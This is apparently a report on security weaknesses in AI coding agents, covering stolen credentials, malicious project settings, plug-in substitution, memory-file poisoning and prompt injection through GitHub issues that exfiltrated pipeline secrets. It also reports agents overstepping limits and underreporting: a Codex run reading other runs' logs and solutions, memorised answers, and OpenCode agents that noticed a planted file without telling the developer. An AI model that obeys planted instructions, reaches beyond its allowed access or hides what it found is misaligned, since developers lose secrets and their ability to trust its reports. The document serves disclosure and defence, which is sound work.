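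Symantec suggests that criminals now value AI credentials as highly as payment cards, but these credentials are still a small part of what infostealers take. IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) reports that keys for AI platforms, mostly OpenAI, made up about 5 per cent of the stolen secrets in Wiz's data, while those for Amazon's cloud service made up 46 per cent. A coding agent's session can often reach cloud keys as well, so the 5 per cent figure understates how much of this theft affects people who use agents.

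### How far the defences go

Short-lived tokens help when there is a delay between theft and use. The second phase of the Nx attack began almost two days after the first, so a GitHub token that expired within a few hours would have been useless by then. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined browser tokens in a collection of infostealer data released on 2 August 2026. That day, 164 of 561 Anthropic tokens (29 per cent) had not reached their expiry date, compared with 94 per cent of Google's. These tokens were for website logins, not Claude Code logins, and the services may have revoked some of them early.

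Making credentials expire does little against malware that acts immediately. ChainDrop searched the memory of build machines for temporary tokens that were never written to disk, and malware that restarts with every session can keep collecting new ones. Unit 42 recommends tying credentials to the machine or job that uses them, so that a stolen copy doesn't work elsewhere. One way to do this is to keep the key in hardware.

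Nx replaced its stored npm tokens with trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release because the build service confirms which repository and workflow produced it. This leaves no long-lived publishing token to steal. Trusted publishing alone might not have stopped the Nx attacker, who had already run code inside the publishing workflow. Nx also requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor. This seems the more important change because an attacker who controls the pipeline can no longer publish without that approval.

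ChainDrop shows the same weakness. According to *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов*, it began with an attack on the keyv package's release process, and the attackers published the infected version through trusted publishing. Unit 42 also found an unused routine that could have published an infected version of another project with genuine provenance. Provenance can confirm where a package was built even when its code is malicious. One flaw in trusted publishing itself left more than 1,500 packages open to attackers, according to Adebayo (2026) in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*.

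Developers can also limit what happens during installation. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would stop running the install scripts of a project's dependencies unless the project allowed them. Robert dates the release to 8 July 2026 and notes that pnpm, a rival program, had made a similar change 18 months earlier. The new npm default would have blocked the install scripts that both the Nx malware and ChainDrop used, but it protects only people who have upgraded.

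Yassin and Rapoport (2026) argue in *Shai-Hulud's New Frontier* that the change is not enough because malware can now start from editor and agent settings. Their point applies mainly to projects that are already infected, since the new default can prevent the initial infection but does not stop a hook already in the folder.

Installing packages inside a container or virtual machine gives broader protection, because malware there can read only what the developer has put inside. This works best if the environment has no personal keys and the developer discards it afterwards. But an agent still needs some credentials. If the environment shares the project folder with the developer's laptop, malware inside it can plant a hook that runs on the laptop later.

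Egress control has a similar gap. Unit 42 recommends that build machines connect only to approved package registries and deployment services. The Nx malware uploaded the stolen data to GitHub, which many development jobs need to reach, so a rule that allowed all traffic to GitHub would have let the upload through.

Cleaning up after an infection takes more than removing the package. ChainDrop left five files across two settings folders, and Unit 42 advises removing all of them. Sonar's findings suggest checking every project on the machine, since a worm may have copied its hooks to others. Unit 42 also warns that saved version lists and download caches can bring the infected package back. The owner should revoke exposed keys at once from a clean machine, because a new key created on the infected one may be stolen too.

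## Claude Code project settings that acted before the user agreed

A repository can bring a hook onto a machine that a worm such as ChainDrop hasn't infected, because Claude Code reads some settings from the project folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, several groups of researchers reported that Claude Code acted on such settings before the user had said whether to trust the folder. Just by opening a stranger's project, a developer could run the stranger's command or send the stranger an API key. Anthropic has fixed those flaws, but it still disagrees with some researchers about what a user accepts by clicking "trust".

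### Settings that travel with the code

Git copies a project's agent settings along with its code. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) explain in *Caught in the Hook* that everyone who clones the repository (copies it to their own machine) therefore gets the same agent behaviour. Shared hooks can format code after each edit, point out where it breaks the team's conventions or stop the agent from changing production files. Shared MCP settings can connect every developer's agent to the same database and GitHub tools without manual setup.

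Sharing settings through the project helps with safety as well as convenience, because a rule against touching production files is little use if half the team has forgotten to install it.

Anyone who can commit to the repository can therefore choose commands that run on other people's machines. An outsider can publish a useful-looking project with harmful settings, or submit a pull request that contains both harmful settings and a genuine fix. Donenfeld and Vanunu of Check Point think reviewers tend to miss such changes because they see configuration files as information about the project rather than as something that runs.

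### What happened at start-up

When a developer starts Claude Code in an unfamiliar folder, a question appears about whether they trust it. In the flawed versions, the harness did too much before anyone could answer:

1. It read the project's settings.
2. It acted on some of them, by starting a program or by contacting a server that the project had chosen.
3. It showed the trust question.
4. The user answered, too late to prevent what had already happened.

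Donenfeld and Vanunu made a test project whose settings started a harmless program. The program opened on top of Claude Code's request for the user's agreement, before the user had answered, and ran with the user's full access.

A project's settings could also let an attacker steal the user's API key. Claude Code includes the key in each request it sends to Anthropic, and the settings could redirect those requests to the attacker's server. Claude Code sent several requests containing the full key before the user had answered the trust question.

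Anthropic's Workspaces feature lets several keys share one store of files. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a single key was enough to read, add or delete files there, including those uploaded by other developers. They therefore argue that a stolen key endangers a whole team, whereas a malicious command compromises one developer's machine. But a command running as the user could often have stolen the key too, so the flaw that let commands run was at least as serious.

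### Dates, versions and scores

Donenfeld and Vanunu reported three flaws and published the details on 25 February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed all three. Two have CVE numbers, which are public identifiers for software flaws. The dates below come from Donenfeld and Vanunu's timeline. The versions and severity scores (on a scale of 0 to 10) come from GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entries *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) and *CVE-2026-21852*.

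| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Advisory published | Versions affected | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks ran without a further prompt once the user had agreed to trust the folder | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 29 August 2025 | Before 1.0.87 | 8.8 (high) |
| Commands ran before the user answered (CVE-2025-59536) | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 3 October 2025 | Before 1.0.111 | 8.7 (high) |
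| API key left the machine before the user answered (CVE-2026-21852) | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 | Before 2.0.65 | 5.3 (medium) |

The hook flaw reported in July was in the wording of the trust question, since the hook ran only after the user had clicked yes. According to GitLab, the warning did not make clear that agreeing would let Claude Code run files in the folder without asking again. Donenfeld and Vanunu had taken the phrase "with your permission" to mean that another prompt would follow. Anthropic fixed the flaw by making the warning clearer.

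GitHub and the NVD disagree on the severity of the key theft. GitHub scored it 5.3 and rated the loss of confidential data as low. Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) reproduces the NVD's assessment, which uses an older version of the scale, rates that loss as high and gives a score of 7.5. The higher rating seems more accurate for a team that keeps files in a shared Workspace.

Donenfeld and Vanunu's timeline also seems to date the fix for the key-theft flaw too late. Nizry reports in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* that Anthropic had fixed a separate group of flaws by 16 December 2025, in version 2.0.71. Version 2.0.65, which fixed the key-theft flaw, must have come out before that, so users probably had the fix at least twelve days earlier than the timeline suggests.

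Nizry, a researcher at Sonar, had found two further ways for a project to run code before the trust question. One used Claude Code's own settings. The other used git, which Claude Code ran at start-up to learn about the project, and whose settings can start other programs. In version 2.0.34, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running one git command before the trust question, but in version 2.0.50 Nizry found another that a project could exploit. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) records a similar flaw involving Yarn, a package manager for JavaScript.

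Nizry points to very similar flaws in older programming tools, with CVE numbers from 2021 and 2022 for Microsoft's VS Code and the JetBrains editors.

### Waiting for the answer

Anthropic says it fixed each case where code ran too early by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the folder before it reads or acts on the project's settings. It advises makers of similar tools to treat opening a project like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the user's disk. Nizry recommends the same approach. Unlike fixing individual commands, it doesn't require anyone to work out in advance which of git's many options could start a program.

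The delay only helps if Claude Code shows the trust dialog when it should. OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* describes a 2026 flaw that let a repository's own settings skip the dialog. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* describes another flaw, in versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, that let a malicious repository appear to be a folder the user already trusted.

A delay also does not protect someone who accepts a malicious folder. Accounts differ on whether the fix for the stolen key does more than delay requests. Donenfeld and Vanunu write that Claude Code now holds back all requests until the user accepts. That change alone would still let the key go to the wrong server after the user accepts. Adversa AI's May 2026 report *TrustFall* states that a project can no longer choose the server.

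### What "trust" tells the user

Anthropic has changed the wording of the trust question more than once. After the reports of 2025, the question came with a warning that the project's MCP settings could run code. Users could trust everything, trust the folder but leave its MCP servers off, or refuse. Adversa AI, a security company, found that Claude Code version 2.1 had replaced this prompt with a shorter question, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?"

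The newer text says that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here", but it doesn't mention MCP servers or list what is about to start. "Here" is also misleading, because a local MCP server isn't confined to the project folder. The option to leave MCP servers off is gone, and the highlighted answer is yes.

A developer who accepts therefore knows where the project came from and perhaps who wrote it, but must have opened the settings files to know which programs will run.

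Adversa AI compared how four command-line agents ask users to trust a project folder. All four had yes as the default answer and started the project's MCP servers once the user accepted. Google's Gemini CLI warned about the servers and listed their names. Cursor's agent warned about them without listing them, and GitHub Copilot's question was as general as Claude Code's. Gemini CLI's list is the most helpful, although the project's author chooses the names and can give a harmful server a harmless-sounding one.

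It is not clear how many people would read a better warning. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts, but that figure covers requests during a session, most of which may have deserved approval. It does not cover the trust question. Adversa AI compares the trust question to the one in VS Code, which it says developers click through dozens of times a week. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that the question never appears in a build pipeline, where nobody is present to answer it.

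### Who is responsible after the click

Anthropic declined Adversa AI's report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks it commits to preventing. In its view, a user who trusts a folder has consented to the project's whole configuration, so code breaks the security boundary only if it runs before that consent. VentureBeat found the same reasoning in Anthropic's replies to several other reports in spring 2026.

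Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but objects that users cannot give informed consent to something the question does not mention. It also finds Anthropic inconsistent because a project that tries to switch off permission prompts triggers a separate red warning, with "No, exit" as the default, but one that approves its own MCP servers does not. Adversa AI points out that those servers can do damage without the model taking any action. Anthropic replied that the two settings work on different surfaces and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence.

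The hook flaw of July 2025 makes Anthropic's position harder to defend. In that case too, code ran after the user had agreed, yet Anthropic treated the unclear wording as a vulnerability and corrected it. Anthropic may see the two cases differently because the current text at least mentions execution.

Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes a problem that better wording would not solve. The maintainer of an open-source project reasonably trusts their own repository. Months later, a stranger opens a pull request, and the maintainer switches to its branch and starts Claude Code to review it. The branch's settings take effect immediately, before the maintainer has read any of the change.

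Anthropic replied that this too was working as designed, because trust in a folder covers whatever the user later brings into it, including other branches, as it does in VS Code. Immersive Labs agrees about VS Code but argues that opening an agent is different because project content can then run. However, ChainDrop could also start from a VS Code setting, so the difference is smaller than Immersive Labs suggests, and editors and agents appear to share the weakness.

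Anthropic's better argument is that developers already install packages from untrusted sources several times a week, so a project they have accepted has plenty of other ways to run code. Asking again after every change would also produce repeated prompts that people stop reading.

Immersive Labs proposes a narrower change, in which Claude Code would record a fingerprint of each settings file when the user grants trust and ask again if a file later changed, naming that file. Immersive Labs concedes that some people would click through these questions too. But settings files presumably change much less often than code, so the questions should be rare enough to stand out. A maintainer about to review a stranger's fix would at least learn that it also changed the agent's settings.

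Adversa AI proposes going further by preventing projects from approving their own MCP servers. Each developer would instead approve shared tools once, in settings kept outside the repository. Teams would lose a little of the automatic setup that made project settings attractive.

Under Anthropic's current position, the user is responsible for everything a trusted folder later contains. Donenfeld and Vanunu advise inspecting settings folders before opening a project and reviewing changes to them as carefully as code. Company administrators can do some of this work, because Claude Code gives centrally managed settings priority over any in a repository. Adversa AI recommends using managed settings to turn off automatic approval of a project's MCP servers. It says individual developers can set up the same protection on their own machines but rarely do.

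### Plugin4Shell

Plug-ins, which add abilities to an agent, can also run code that differs from what someone approved. Red Hat (2026) warns that Claude Code plug-ins run outside any sandbox with all the user's permissions, and that a user who reinstalls one gets whatever its repository then contains. A marketplace, the catalogue from which people install plug-ins, can guard against unreviewed changes by pinning a plug-in to a version that a reviewer has checked. The marketplace records that version's commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies an exact snapshot of the code, and the agent is then supposed to install only that snapshot.

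On 17 September 2026, three researchers at the security company AIR disclosed that pinning a plug-in to a specific version did not guarantee that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot or Gemini CLI would install that version. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, the agents requested the pinned version but never verified that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plug-in's repository could therefore substitute other code, even if a company had reviewed and pinned the plug-in, and the installation would still look correct.

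AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim need not do anything when it happens. But the victim must already have a plug-in from a marketplace, and the attacker must control that plug-in's repository. Such control may not be hard to get, since AIR reports that takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills, another kind of add-on, affected 134,000 agents. AIR also sells a plug-in marketplace, and says that customers who used it were not exposed to Plugin4Shell. Its headline figure of millions of affected agents counts those that were vulnerable, not those that were attacked.

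The repair is a small check in which the agent compares what arrived with the pinned version and stops if they differ (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). AIR argues that marketplaces cannot fully solve the problem because the substitution happens inside the agent. A marketplace could refuse plug-ins from some code-hosting sites, but this would exclude sites that the agents officially support and would not help users of Gemini CLI, where the fault takes a different form.

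By 21 September, Anthropic had released a fix for the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI had released one in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for GitHub Copilot. Google will not fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product. Gemini CLI has the most informative trust question Adversa AI found, but people who continue to use it will still have a plug-in pin that the agent does not check.

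## Memory files and other state carried into later sessions

A memory file affects the agent only because the agent reads it, unlike the project settings that could start programs before a user agreed. In October 2026, researchers at Ruhr-Universität Bochum tested whether altered memory files would lead agents to write insecure code. They measured little effect on the code, but one of the two agents almost never told the developer about the file. A study of agents working on Quran recitations found that information can also pass between sessions without an attack.

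### How one edit reaches every later session

In Claude Code, people usually write their instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, separate from the notes that Claude writes for itself. Anthropic recommends using the file for whatever a developer would otherwise have to explain again, such as how to build the project. Like project settings, the file is stored in the repository, so an edit affects every session that anyone starts from an updated copy, until someone reverses the edit. The harness also rereads the file from disk whenever it summarizes a long conversation.

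Many other agents use AGENTS.md for the same purpose, and Claude Code reads it by default if it finds no CLAUDE.md. One edit to AGENTS.md can therefore affect several products.

The agent might not follow a memory file, because the harness supplies it as context and does not enforce it. This makes any instructions an attacker puts in the file less reliable, but it also weakens a team's own safety rules there.

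In local sessions, Claude Code saves Claude's own notes by default. It stores them in the user's home folder, outside the repository, so colleagues who review code changes never see them.

### The Bochum experiment

For *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) used SecRepoBench, which has 318 tasks from 27 C and C++ projects. In each task, the agent fills in a missing piece of code. To limit the computing required, they kept only projects whose tasks finished in under five minutes. From these they chose 36 tasks, three for each of 12 types of security weakness.

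The tests covered Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode running either Qwen 3.8 27B or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. OpenCode is an agent that works with models from different companies. Each combination of agent and model attempted every task three times: without a memory file, with a file written to encourage that type of weakness, and with a more forceful version of the file. The developer's request was harmless and stayed the same in all three attempts.

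The researchers counted code as secure if it compiled and an input known to crash the flawed original no longer caused a fault. They also ran each project's ordinary tests to see whether the code worked.

The altered files changed the share of secure results by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. In four of the six comparisons, agents produced secure code slightly more often with the altered file than without it. The researchers also paired the results by task, matching each result without a file to one with a file. They dropped six Qwen tasks with missing results, which left 204 pairs. In 30 of these pairs, only one of the two results was secure. It was the result with the file in 15 pairs and the result without it in the other 15.

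This does not show that such files are harmless. The researchers calculate that chance could explain any shift of fewer than six tasks in a set of 36, or about 17 percentage points. A file that made one task in ten insecure would be a serious attack, and this experiment could easily have missed it. However, the conditions favoured the attacker, because the altered file was the only instruction file in the repository. The experiment also had no harmless memory file for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of bad guidance from the effect of having a file at all. The researchers plan to add one and to run each task at least three times.

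### What the agents told the developer

Claude Code named the memory file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one session, it said it had followed the file and warned that a malformed input could still cause a fault. The code was insecure, but a developer who read the message would have learned about the weakness and its source.

With either model, OpenCode almost never mentioned the file in its final message, but it did so far more often in its reasoning, the text a model produces before it answers. DeepSeek's reasoning called the file an attack in a third of sessions with the forceful version and in none with the milder one. Across both models, the reasoning called the file an attack in 18 sessions, but the final message mentioned the file in only four of them. Claude Code never called the file an attack, though it records only a summary of its reasoning.

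Recognising the attack did not reliably protect the code. In three of the 18 sessions, the agent wrote insecure code for a task it had completed securely without the file. In one of these, DeepSeek had decided to ignore the file. In two other sessions, the agent wrote secure code for a task it had completed insecurely without the file.

The numbers are too small to tell whether the file influenced DeepSeek anyway. Agents also write insecure code without any attacker, so DeepSeek may have ignored the file and then made an ordinary mistake. The developer has to test the code in either case.

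### Instructions to take a specific action

Planted instructions had a much clearer effect when they called for a specific action. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) put such instructions into the memory files of a made-up workspace and gave Claude Code and Codex ordinary tasks, with ten trials for each combination. The first two result columns below come from single sessions, and the last comes from separate three-session sequences.

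| Model | Wrote code that exposes a private key | Installed a package with known flaws | Key instruction still in the file after three sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

Opus 4.7 refused every time to expose the key, but it never removed the instruction. When it encountered another planted instruction, it warned the user and offered to delete the lines. An agent arguably should ask before rewriting its user's files, but if the user does not respond, a later session with a weaker model may follow the instruction.

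GPT-5.2 moved the instruction into a file that loads automatically and told the user to install the package, so its zero for the package does not mean that it recognised an attack.

The effects can also outlast the instruction. In the three-session sequences, Haiku exposed the key 60 per cent of the time in the first session and 100 per cent of the time in the last. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to the code from the first session, which made the same request look normal later. Cleaning the memory file would not remove that code.

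In early attempts, Gadgil and colleagues had little success using outside text to make agents rewrite their own memory files. An attacker may find it easier to submit a pull request or share a ready-made configuration for others to copy. Gadgil and colleagues also cite a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious npm package altered Claude Code's saved memory. Anthropic closed that route in version 2.1.50.

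### Runs that could read one another's work

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, had Claude Code and Codex write software for a Quran memorisation app. The software had to identify the verses in a noisy transcript and split the text by verse. In each run, the agent repeatedly changed its code, checked the score and kept any improvement, for up to an hour or 30 attempts. Each agent did three runs in each of two rounds. The comparison depended on the runs being independent.

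In the second round, the researchers started a Codex run in a git worktree, an extra working folder that shares a project history database with the repository's other folders. The agent read logs from the first round and a Claude run's unfinished solution through that database, so Codex's score no longer measured what it would have achieved alone.

In two runs, Claude Code also saved notes addressed to "future runs on this repo" in its long-term memory without being asked. No later run loaded the notes, but only because the researchers never reused a folder path. The instructions did not forbid any of this, and the agents did not need harmful intent to use whatever information they could reach.

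Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the Codex run and a Claude run that could see the test data, and repeated both. They then gave each run a fresh copy of the repository with a single commit and no earlier history, other branches, logs or test data.

The first round is harder to repair because all six runs shared one history database. All three Codex solutions in that round contained memorised answers, and none of the Claude solutions did. The researchers argue that copying could not explain this, because a run that copied a solution without memorised answers would not have gained any. That rules out Claude's solutions as the source of the answers, but a later Codex run could have copied them from an earlier one, so the three cases may not be independent.

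The memorised answers disappeared in the second round. This can't be attributed to separate copies alone, because the researchers had also stopped showing the agents the correct answers and had told them about a test on unseen recordings.

### Integrity and confidentiality

The two experiments involve different security properties. The altered memory files tested integrity, which is whether a later session can trust what it loads. The Codex run raised a confidentiality problem, because the logs it read were accurate but it should not have had access to them. Claude's saved notes raised both problems, because they could have given a later run information from an earlier one and misled it if they were wrong.

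A measure that protects one property may not protect the other. The Bochum researchers put each task in a fresh folder with one commit and no history, much like the copies in the recitation study, but the agents still loaded the altered file because it was part of that commit. Reviewing every memory file would not have stopped Codex from reading another run's work.

Some products keep memory in a shared service, where one user's information can reach another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with made-up users in which either separate stores or ownership checks blocked such leaks. GitHub's Copilot Memory keeps facts about a repository within that repository. According to GitHub (2026), it creates these facts only from the actions of people who can change the repository, and only people who can read the repository can use them. The first rule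 makes it harder to plant false facts, and the second limits who can see the stored facts.

### Tested measures and proposals

Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend reviewing memory files as carefully as code, and Gadgil and colleagues want explicit review of changes to the most influential files. Neither group tested whether reviewers would notice harmful guidance. A keyword filter would have missed the Bochum files. Claude's own notes need a separate check. Anthropic lets users open them and offers a log of which instruction files load. Anthropic's built-in audit looks for outdated or contradictory instructions, so it may miss a malicious instruction that fits the project.

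Separate repository copies are better supported by evidence, at least as a defence against leaks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that the repository history supplied with some programming tests included the later fixes. After the researchers removed this history, none of eight models scored higher on the 300 tasks they compared, and Opus 4.7's success rate fell by 8.0 percentage points. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) considers it reasonable for an agent to look at the history, because a human developer would, but it also uses single-commit copies.

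*Code Isn't Memory* (2026) notes that deleting the references to old versions leaves those versions recoverable. An audit of 386 session records after a fuller clean-up found five more leaks through older history that the clean-up had deliberately kept. A single-commit copy removes this history too, but an agent doing real maintenance may need it.

A fresh folder alone gives less separation than a disposable environment, which can discard saved notes along with the project. If the folder is a worktree, it shares the repository's history, and Claude Code gives all worktrees of a repository the same saved notes. Deleting the folder does not delete those notes, so a new copy at the same path might load them.

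At least one product expires memories, though mainly to remove stale information. GitHub deletes a Copilot memory after 28 days without use, but the timer may restart whenever Copilot checks and uses the entry, so a planted memory that remains useful to the agent could survive indefinitely. Waiting a few sessions does not help either. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) reports tests in which planted memories still worked 51 to 61 per cent of the time after as many as eight intervening sessions.

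Checking memory files at session start is still mostly a proposal. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that classifiers, which screen text for signs of an attack, "will need to become more commonplace" at session start. Gadgil and colleagues also recommend stricter checks at that point, and the Bochum researchers plan to build and test some.

Researchers have tested similar checks on other memory systems. In *HEAMS* (2026), screening memories at both storage and recall reduced the share of attacks that influenced an answer from 60 per cent to about 11 per cent. The defence in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* instead records each memory's origin when the agent saves it, and restricts what memories from untrusted sources can authorise. It blocked all 1,152 trials of four published attacks without reducing performance on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a simpler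 option in Codex, where a user can prevent sessions that used web search or connected tools from generating memories. Origin is less helpful for a project's instruction file, because harmful and legitimate instructions may come from the same repository.

GitHub's check compares a stored fact with the code it cites before an agent uses the fact. GitHub planted false facts in test repositories and says that agents consistently caught and corrected them, but does not give the number of cases. Those facts were easier to catch because they contradicted the existing code, which bad advice about how to write new code might not do.

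Checks can also remove useful memories. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested several such checks on ordinary, attack-free conversations. One withheld at least one memory from 14.9 per cent of questions, and a blind audit of 50 sampled removals found only 2 justified. The assistant's accuracy did not measurably fall, but a coding agent that loses a project rule might make a more serious mistake. The filter in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) rejected all 23 entries it considered, leaving the agent with no stored memories.

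## Agents in build pipelines that held repository secrets

Getting harmful instructions into a project's memory file usually takes an accepted pull request or a shared configuration. In some build pipelines, an outsider can get such instructions to an agent just by opening an issue, because the project starts an agent on every new issue. In 2026, researchers got agents from Anthropic, Google, GitHub and OpenAI to reveal pipeline secrets. That February, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of the coding agent Cline.

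### Why projects run agents on strangers' text

A popular open-source project can receive more issues and pull requests than its maintainers have time to read. An agent can label a new issue, spot a duplicate, suggest an answer or review a proposed change. Projects set the agent to start automatically when an issue or pull request arrives, because that saves the most work.

GitHub Actions, GitHub's build pipeline service, runs workflows, which are files in the repository that list jobs and the events that start them, such as a new issue. According to Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the machine that runs a job may receive a repository token, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys for other companies' services along with the code. Even an agent that only labels issues needs a key to call its model and a repository token.

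By default, everything in a GitHub action runs in the same trust domain, according to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026). An agent can therefore read the secrets of the job it runs in and send data to any address.

Pull requests from strangers usually come from a fork, which is a copy of the repository under another account. By default, GitHub gives workflows triggered by these pull requests read-only access and withholds secrets from them. A project can override the withholding of secrets, and has a reason to if its agent needs a model key to run. These restrictions don't cover workflows triggered by new issues.

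Microsoft recommends a test it calls the "Agents Rule of Two": a workflow should never combine untrusted text, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and a way to change something or send data out. An agent that labels issues can easily have all three, since it reads a stranger's text, holds a model key and can post a public comment.

### Comment and Control

*Comment and Control*, by the security researcher Aonan Guan, described attacks on three such agents on 15 April 2026. Guan first found a flaw in Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for checking pull requests. He then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test Google's Gemini CLI Action, which responds to issues, and GitHub Copilot Agent, which writes pull requests for issues assigned to it.

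The name is a pun on "command and control", the usual term for the servers attackers use to direct malware. These attacks needed no such server, because the instructions arrived as ordinary GitHub text and the stolen secrets also left through GitHub.

| Tool | What the researchers obtained | Where it appeared | Bounty | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token | A review comment and the pipeline's log | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
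| Gemini CLI Action | A Gemini API key | A public comment on the issue | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | A pull request | $500 | Called it a known limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions |

According to Guan, any other secret on the runner was also within reach.

The first two tools could start as soon as the attacker's text arrived. Copilot started only when someone at the project assigned it the issue, but the attacker could hide the instructions in text that GitHub does not display, so the person assigning the issue would see only a harmless request.

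Copilot had more protection than the other agents. GitHub removed secrets from the environment of the commands the agent ran, scanned its outgoing changes for keys, and restricted its network access. Guan got past all three measures. Other programs in the same job still held the secrets, and the scanner recognised keys only in their usual form. The network filter had to allow GitHub, where Copilot delivers its work, so the data left through GitHub, as in the Nx attack.

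Anthropic rated the flaw in its tool 9.4 out of 10 for severity but replied that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The company now advises in its documentation that the tool be used only on trusted pull requests and that a maintainer's approval be required before workflows run for outside contributors. The advice is sound, but following it gives up much of the benefit of automatic review, because projects most need to check contributions from strangers.

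GitHub initially closed Guan's report, saying that it knew of the issue and could not reproduce the attack. It reopened the report after Guan used Copilot's code to show that GitHub had designed the software to prevent this kind of leak.

Guan doubted that the other two fixes went far enough. In an update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan noted that Google's new instructions left the agent with the same tools as before. Guan also said the attack on Anthropic's reviewer still worked in principle because the reviewer kept more tools than it needed, but had not attempted a full attack on the repaired version.

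Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the three companies had assigned a CVE number or published an advisory. Projects often stay on one version of a tool, and Guan knew of some still using a vulnerable one. Guan told Lyons that without an advisory, those users "may never know they are vulnerable".

The companies may have seen the problem as a limit of the design that no single version would fix, as GitHub's reply suggests. But Anthropic changed its tool, so the version a project ran mattered. Anthropic had paid Guan in November 2025, about five months before the attack became public.

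### The Cline release of February 2026

Guan reports no real victims, but there were some in Cline's case, after its maintainers added an issue-triage workflow on 21 December 2025. The workflow used Claude Code to read and sort new issues. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands on the runner.

The triage job seemed to hold little worth stealing. Its repository token could edit issues but not code, and the only other secret it received directly was an Anthropic API key. The publishing credentials belonged to a separate workflow that released a test version every night.

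But the two workflows shared a cache, which stores files so that later jobs run faster. An attacker who took over the triage job could leave altered files in the cache. The nightly job would then load those files and run them with access to the publishing credentials.

Anyone who stole the credentials for Cline's nightly test releases could also publish an update for all of Cline's users. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that npm ties a token to a package, and Cline used one npm package for both its nightly and its ordinary releases. The two marketplaces that carry Cline's editor extension tie tokens to the publisher, so the nightly tokens also worked for the ordinary extension.

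Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. Khan tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received only an automated ticket number. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly workflow failed several times in a way that suggested someone had already tampered with the cache, perhaps using a research tool that Khan had published.

Khan made the flaw public on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. The next day, someone anonymously emailed Khan claiming to have working Cline credentials, and Khan told Cline. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old publishing tokens.

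Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. It had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens but did not list the exposed one. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m., about eight hours later.

The unauthorised version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. Cline found no other differences from the previous release except the version number. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), considered the overall impact low, partly because the installation didn't start OpenClaw's background service. The attacker could have used the same token to publish a worm that steals credentials.

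Neither Cline nor Khan says how many people installed the release. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes a grith.ai blog post that reports about 4,000 downloads, not machines. The number of developers affected may be well below 4,000, because one machine can download a package several times and build pipelines download packages too.

The grith.ai post also states as fact that the attacker obtained the token by planting an instruction in an issue title. Khan calls the triage workflow the most obvious path but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. Cline's account explains how such an attack could have worked but does not identify the issue that started it.

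Cline has since removed its AI triage workflows and stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. It also now checks that an old credential no longer works before treating it as revoked. The cache change prevents an attacker from using an issue to reach a release. The credential check would have prevented the February release even after the credentials were stolen.

Like Nx, Cline replaced its npm tokens with trusted publishing. Plate recommends that every project turn off publishing with ordinary tokens when it makes this change, because otherwise a stolen token still works. Khan had also suggested giving the nightly version its own package and credentials, a step that is not on Cline's list of changes.

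### Repeated fixes and further flaws

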